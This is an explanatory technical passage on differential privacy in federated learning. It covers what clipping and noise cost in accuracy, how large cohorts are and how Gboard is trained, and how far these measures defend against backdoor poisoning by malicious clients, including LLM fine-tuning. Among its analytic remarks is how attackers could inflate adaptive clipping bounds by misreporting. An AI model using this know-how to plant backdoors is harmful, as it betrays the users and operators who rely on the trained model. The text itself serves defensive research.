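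Zhang and colleagues measured the two losses separately on CIFAR-10, with 80 of 1,920 clients per round. They set C to half the average length of an update and chose the noise for ε = 1.5.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer network | 616,000 | 51.9% | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 66.0% | 4.83 | −0.18 |
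| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 76.4% | 0.53 | 5.15 |

Clipping caused most of the small network's loss of accuracy, and noise caused most of the large one's. Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-18 produces updates of similar length on different clients, so clipping distorts their average less. Uneven data makes clipping distort the average more. On handwritten digits, clipping lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.19 points when clients had similar data and by 3.60 points when they did not.

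The number of parameters does not fully explain the loss from noise. On the digits, MobileNetV2 lost 1.62 points with 2.3 million parameters, while AlexNet lost 0.16 with 3.3 million. MobileNetV2 has 24 layers and AlexNet has seven, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more sensitive to noise.

### Noise longer than the update

Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested weak differential privacy with σ = 0.002 and a clipping bound of 1 in *Venomancer*, a paper about a backdoor attack. Their ResNet-18 network had about 11.2 million parameters, so the noise had a length of about 6.7, while the average of the clipped updates could be at most 1 long.

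A model can survive noise that is longer than its update because the noise spreads over all directions. Along the direction of a useful update of length 1, its standard deviation is only 0.002. In the other directions, the harm depends on how sharply the loss curves. If κᵢ is the curvature along parameter i, noise raises the expected loss by about

½σ² · (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_d).

With σ = 0.002 and 11.2 million parameters, the estimated rise in loss is 22.4 times the average curvature. An average curvature of 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.02, which is hardly noticeable, but one of 0.1 would raise it by 2.2, close to the 2.3 loss of random guessing among ten classes. The approximation holds only for small changes, but it shows why σ√d alone cannot predict the damage.

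Noise also accumulates over rounds. If training removed none of it, adding noise of length 6.7 in each of a thousand rounds would produce total noise of length about 212.

In the *Venomancer* experiment, accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 68.5% without a defence, 66.3% with clipping and 10.3% with clipping and noise, which is about the level of random guessing. These runs included an attacker, but the small drop with clipping alone suggests that the noise caused the collapse. Nguyen and colleagues describe adding the noise to the clients' updates. With 20 clients per round, independent noise on each update would still have a length of about 1.5 after averaging, more than the longest possible average update.

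### How the error depends on σ, d, n and the number of rounds

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence bound for federated averaging with clipping and noise. It limits the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero when training has reached a point where no small step improves the model. In simplified form,

average of α‖∇F‖² ≤ 4(F₀ − F*)/(ηhQT) + 2ηLdσ²/(hnQ) + further terms.

Here

- F₀ is the loss at the start and F* the lowest possible loss,
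- T is the number of rounds, and Q is the number of steps a client takes per round,
- η is the server's learning rate and h the clients',
- L is the largest curvature of the loss,
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each of the n updates, and
- α is the average factor by which clipping shortens updates.

The F₀ term shrinks as training continues, but the noise term does not, because it does not contain T. With fixed settings, the model therefore stops improving once its error reaches a level set by the noise. Doubling σ quadruples the noise term, doubling d doubles it, and doubling n halves it. The other terms cover ordinary sampling error, differences between clients and the bias from clipping. When α on the left is small, the same right-hand side allows a larger gradient, which reflects the slower learning.

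A lower server learning rate reduces the noise term but slows progress from the starting point. If the server chooses η to minimise the sum of the two terms shown, that sum is proportional to

σ√(d/(nT)).

A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as many clients per round, or ten times as many rounds, to reach the same error. The bound is pessimistic for real networks because it multiplies the number of parameters, d, by the largest curvature, as if the loss curved that sharply in every direction.

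More rounds help less if the noise has to meet a privacy target. In the formula that Das and colleagues use, σ grows with √T at a fixed ε, which cancels the benefit of longer training. The remaining error is of order √(d · ln(1/δ))/(Nε), where N is the total number of clients. Das and colleagues note that no method can do better in general on convex problems with bounded gradients.

Cohort size also drops out of this expression, but the expression holds only when ε is small compared with n²T/N². For a million clients, 1,000 per round and 1,500 rounds, n²T/N² is 0.0015. Typical values of ε in large deployments are far above that, and larger cohorts still help in that range.

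### Larger cohorts

With central differential privacy, the noise on the average has standard deviation zC/n. A server can therefore double z and keep accuracy about the same if it also doubles the cohort. Andrew and colleagues used this rule to estimate how many clients a useful private model needs. With 100 clients per round, they looked for the largest z that kept performance within a relative 5% of a run without noise. They then scaled up z and the cohort until ε reached 5, assuming a population of one million clients.

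The last column of the table is z/n, the share of the cohort whose joint push equals the noise in one direction.

| Task | Largest z with 100 clients | Clients per round for ε = 5 | Malicious share that the noise matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.03 | 2,350 | 0.03% |
| Recognising handwritten characters | 0.10 | 573 | 0.1% |
| Reconstructing handwritten characters | 0.03 | 2,290 | 0.03% |
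| Shakespeare's text | 0.10 | 570 | 0.1% |
| Next word on Stack Overflow | 0.01 | 8,550 | 0.01% |
| Tags on Stack Overflow | 0.01 | 8,550 | 0.01% |

Andrew and colleagues tested noise levels about three times apart, so the true limits on how much noise a model can tolerate may be somewhat higher. Even so, noise that reduces accuracy only slightly is at most about as large as the shift that one malicious client in a thousand can cause in the average update. In a cohort of 100, a single malicious client can shift the average by 10 to 100 times that noise. In most backdoor experiments, 3% to 20% of clients are malicious, so noise this small cannot mask their updates.

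A larger cohort therefore makes the defence cheaper against a fixed number of malicious devices, but not against a fixed share of them.

### Keyboard models at Google

Google has trained models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, with large cohorts and enough noise to give formal privacy guarantees. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models, trained on populations of roughly 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion of their guarantees gives an ε between about 4.5 and 16. By the time of the paper, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had such guarantees.

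The Google team tested the cohort rule by training one model with 500 clients per round and z = 0.54, and another with 6,500 clients per round and z = 7, so that the noise on the average was nearly the same. On more than three language tasks, the larger cohort gave similar or slightly better final accuracy. This supports the rule, but both runs contained noise, so the comparison doesn't measure the total accuracy lost to noise.

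Training for British English used 6,500 clients, z = 7 and a clipping bound of 5, so one draw of noise has a standard deviation of 0.0054 per parameter. For next-word models with 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters, the noise would have a length of 8 to 11, about twice that of the longest possible average update. These models have a single recurrent layer, which may make them less sensitive to noise than a deep image network.

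Gboard's training algorithm, DP-FTRL, also lets less noise build up. Ordinary central differential privacy adds a new draw of noise every round, so the model contains 2,000 draws after 2,000 rounds. DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a binary tree and adds one draw to each branch's sum. The running total after 2,000 rounds contains at most 11 draws, although each must be larger for the same privacy. Google chose DP-FTRL because it doesn't require clients to be selected at random. Phones can join only when they are charging and on an unmetered network, so the server has limited control over which ones take part.

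This design was not tested against backdoors. At z = 7, one draw of noise is as large as the combined push of seven malicious phones among 6,500, but repeated pushes stand out more when less noise accumulates. A timer on each phone limits how often the phone takes part, and for the Spanish model at least 313 rounds passed between two contributions from the same phone. In the published algorithm, each phone also clips its own update. A malicious phone might ignore both the timer and the clipping unless the server can enforce them.

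### Adaptive clipping

Honest updates change in length during training and differ greatly between tasks. Across the six tasks of Andrew and colleagues, the useful range for C ran from 0.22 to 135. Their method adjusts C automatically in four steps:

1. Each client sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its update is no longer than C and 0 otherwise.
2. The server averages the bits and adds a little noise, which gives an estimate b of the share of updates within the bound.
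3. It multiplies C by exp(−0.2(b − 0.5)), so C rises if more than half of the updates are too long and falls if fewer are.
4. It uses the new C, which moves towards the median length, in the next round.

With 100 clients and z = 1, clipping to the median requires only 0.5% more noise on the updates to keep the same privacy guarantee. It did about as well as the best fixed bound on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, predicting tags on Stack Overflow, it scored 51.5 and the best fixed bound scored 56.1.

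The Google team found that a fixed clipping bound worked as well as adaptive clipping or slightly better. A German model trained with adaptive clipping made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The team still found adaptive clipping useful for estimating a good fixed bound.

If the noise scales with C, adaptive clipping leaves the ratio of the attacker's push to the noise unchanged. But malicious clients can raise C by lying about their bits. If a fraction f of the cohort always reports that its updates are too long, C settles where a fraction 0.5/(1 − f) of honest updates are no longer than C. With 10% malicious clients this is the 56th percentile instead of the 50th, so the attack matters little when few clients are malicious. With 30% it is the 71st percentile, and once half of the clients are malicious, C can grow without limit.

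Some later methods give the server less control over the clipping bound. Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026), in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, let every client set its own bound for each layer in each round, using the median length of its gradients. They report a better balance of privacy, accuracy and efficiency on a regression task. A malicious client could choose its own bound, which is an obvious weakness in a defence against backdoors. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the server sets the next round's bound to the median length of the updates it has received, so one client has little influence over it.

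Das and colleagues propose scaling every update to length C, including those shorter than C. At ε = 5, this raised accuracy by more than 2.8% on CIFAR-100 and 1.5% on CIFAR-10 compared with clipping. The maximum update length is the same as under clipping, but a small malicious update that clipping would have left unchanged is now scaled up to C.

### Pretrained models

Pretraining on public data reduces F₀, the loss at the start of federated training. For Gboard, the Google team pretrained models on text from public web pages and, at the same z, reached the same accuracy about 1,000 rounds sooner. The benefit levelled off with more pretraining.

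Fewer rounds give an attacker fewer chances to push the model. If training takes 2,000 rounds instead of 3,000, the ratio of total push to accumulated noise falls by about 18%, assuming that honest training undoes none of the pushes. But a pretrained model is closer to convergence, where honest updates counteract an attacker less. Clipping and noise during federated training also don't protect against a backdoor already in the public data.

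### Fewer parameters and large language models

Freezing most of a model's parameters reduces the length of the noise vector, σ√d, without changing the noise's size in any one direction. If the server accepts changes to only a hundredth of the parameters, the length falls tenfold, and the noise still hides an attacker's change to those parameters equally well. The shorter noise may do less to break a fragile backdoor. The server must also block changes to the frozen parameters, because an attacker could put the backdoor in any that clients can change and that receive no noise.

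The large language model experiments in *When the Aggregator Cheats* suggest that training fewer parameters may preserve less accuracy than this calculation implies. The attacker in the study is the server, but the runs without an attack show how the noise affects accuracy. Four clients trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. They clipped each update to a length of 5 and added noise with a multiplier of 10⁻⁴, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0005. Multipliers of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and above seriously disrupted training.

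Training at a multiplier of 10⁻⁴ was stable but costly. Another language model graded the answers out of ten:

| Training method | Score without clipping or noise | Score with both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 7.69 | 3.69 |
| LoRA | 7.46 | 3.85 |

LoRA freezes the original model and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, here roughly a tenth as many as in the model. The noise on one update has a length of about 45 when clients train all the parameters and about 14 with LoRA. Scores fell by 4.0 points with full training and only slightly less, 3.6 points, with LoRA. The comparison does not separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, and clipping may account for much of the drop. LoRA also multiplies two of its added matrices together, so noise in one changes the effect of the other.

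Averaging four updates halves the noise, to 0.00025 per parameter. If that were the most noise a server could add to an average of updates clipped to 5 without losing too much accuracy, it would need 20,000 clients per round for z = 1. The noise would match the shift that 0.005% of the clients could cause, a lower percentage than for any of the smaller models that Andrew and colleagues tested. This estimate comes from one model and dataset, and a different C or learning rate might allow more noise.

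### Who bears the cost

Average accuracy can hide large losses for small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. They used centralised DP-SGD with C = 1 and z = 0.8, which gave ε = 6.23.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
| --- | --- | --- |
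| No clipping or noise | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the harm came from the combination. The model made more errors on the 8s, so their gradients were larger. These gradients could outweigh the noise until clipping limited each 8 to the same maximum contribution as any other image, and a batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches at the same z reduced it but increased ε.

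Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in other tasks. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A tweet classifier lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples.

In their federated experiment, they trained a next-word model on Reddit posts, with 100 of 80,000 users per round. With clipping and noise, overall accuracy was over 18%, close to the ordinary model's 18.3%, but training took two to three times as many rounds. The model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for users with larger ones, and much better for users with very small ones. It tended to predict only the most common words. The noise had σ = 0.001 with C = 10, so z was only 0.01, far too small for a strong privacy guarantee. Even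 this little noise, together with clipping, can change which users get accurate predictions.

Later researchers have tried to measure and reduce this inequality. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure by Esipova and colleagues that compares how much accuracy each group is expected to lose when privacy is added. In the digit experiment, the loss is 20 points for the 8s and 1 point for the 2s, a gap of 19. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for ways to prevent such gaps during training.

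### Whether rare honest data looks like a backdoor

Clipping and noise affect honest and malicious updates of the same size in the same way. If m clients send updates in the same direction, each at the maximum length that clipping allows, the ratio of their combined update to the noise is m/z, whether they are attackers or speakers of a rare dialect. Noise that hides the updates of two malicious clients should therefore also hide those of two honest clients who have the only examples of something unusual.

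Differential privacy limits how much these two clients can improve the model's accuracy on their unusual inputs. If a model trained without them would be right on those inputs 10% of the time, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 their participation can raise this to at most 27%, on average over training runs. The same limit applies to two malicious clients.

One objection is that honest minorities are often larger than groups of attackers. If 5% of clients share a dialect and 0.1% are malicious, some noise levels can block the attack and still let the model learn the dialect. This objection holds for large minorities, but not for groups as small as the attack the server wants to stop. Even the 8s in the digit experiment, at 0.9% of the data, lost 20 points of accuracy.

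A more fundamental objection is that a backdoor usually contradicts common data, while rare honest data usually does not. A 3 with a few altered pixels still looks like a 3, so ordinary 3s teach the model to ignore the trigger. A rare 8 shares strokes with other digits, which may help the model recognise it. Two experiments support this objection. In one, clipping at 1 without noise almost eliminated the backdoor that Du and colleagues planted in a digit classifier. In the other, the same bound lowered accuracy on the rare 8s only from 97% to 93%. The contrast is large, although the networks and training settings differed.

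When the attacker uses rare inputs that nobody else has, the backdoor contradicts little in the honest data. In the Southwest Airlines experiment, the noise that stopped such a backdoor also made the model worse at giving the correct label. The comparison between rare honest data and backdoors is therefore sound for rare-input attacks, but much weaker for visible triggers on ordinary images.

An attacker may even have an advantage over an honest minority, because it can choose updates that exactly reach the clipping bound and all point in the same direction. Updates from honest clients with unusual data vary with that data and partly cancel out.

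### Comparing defences fairly

Measuring attack success and accuracy at one setting per defence is not enough to rank defences, because almost any defence can lower attack success further by giving up more accuracy. In the *Venomancer* experiment, weak differential privacy had by far the lowest attack success of the defences tested, at 10.7%, but only because the model had stopped working. Researchers should instead vary C and σ over a wide range, plot attack success against main-task accuracy, and compare defences at the same loss of accuracy, such as one, two or five points.

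Each curve should include a point for clipping without noise. Without it, readers may mistake protection or accuracy loss caused by clipping for an effect of the noise. Researchers should also tune the learning rate separately for each setting, as Andrew and colleagues did. Otherwise, a model that is only learning more slowly can appear to have lost accuracy permanently.

Researchers should also measure the cost in accuracy without an attacker, as Dao and colleagues do, by comparing runs with and without the defence.

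Several training runs are necessary because both the noise and the choice of clients are random. If an attack succeeds in one training run out of five, there is a 33% chance of seeing no success in five runs. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Papers should report the individual runs as well as the average, because an average attack success of 50% could mean that the attack works half the time on every model or every time on half of the models.

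Researchers should report accuracy for small groups, including clients with unusual data, and measure each group's drop in accuracy against its own baseline. Each group needs enough test examples to detect a drop. With 100 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed.
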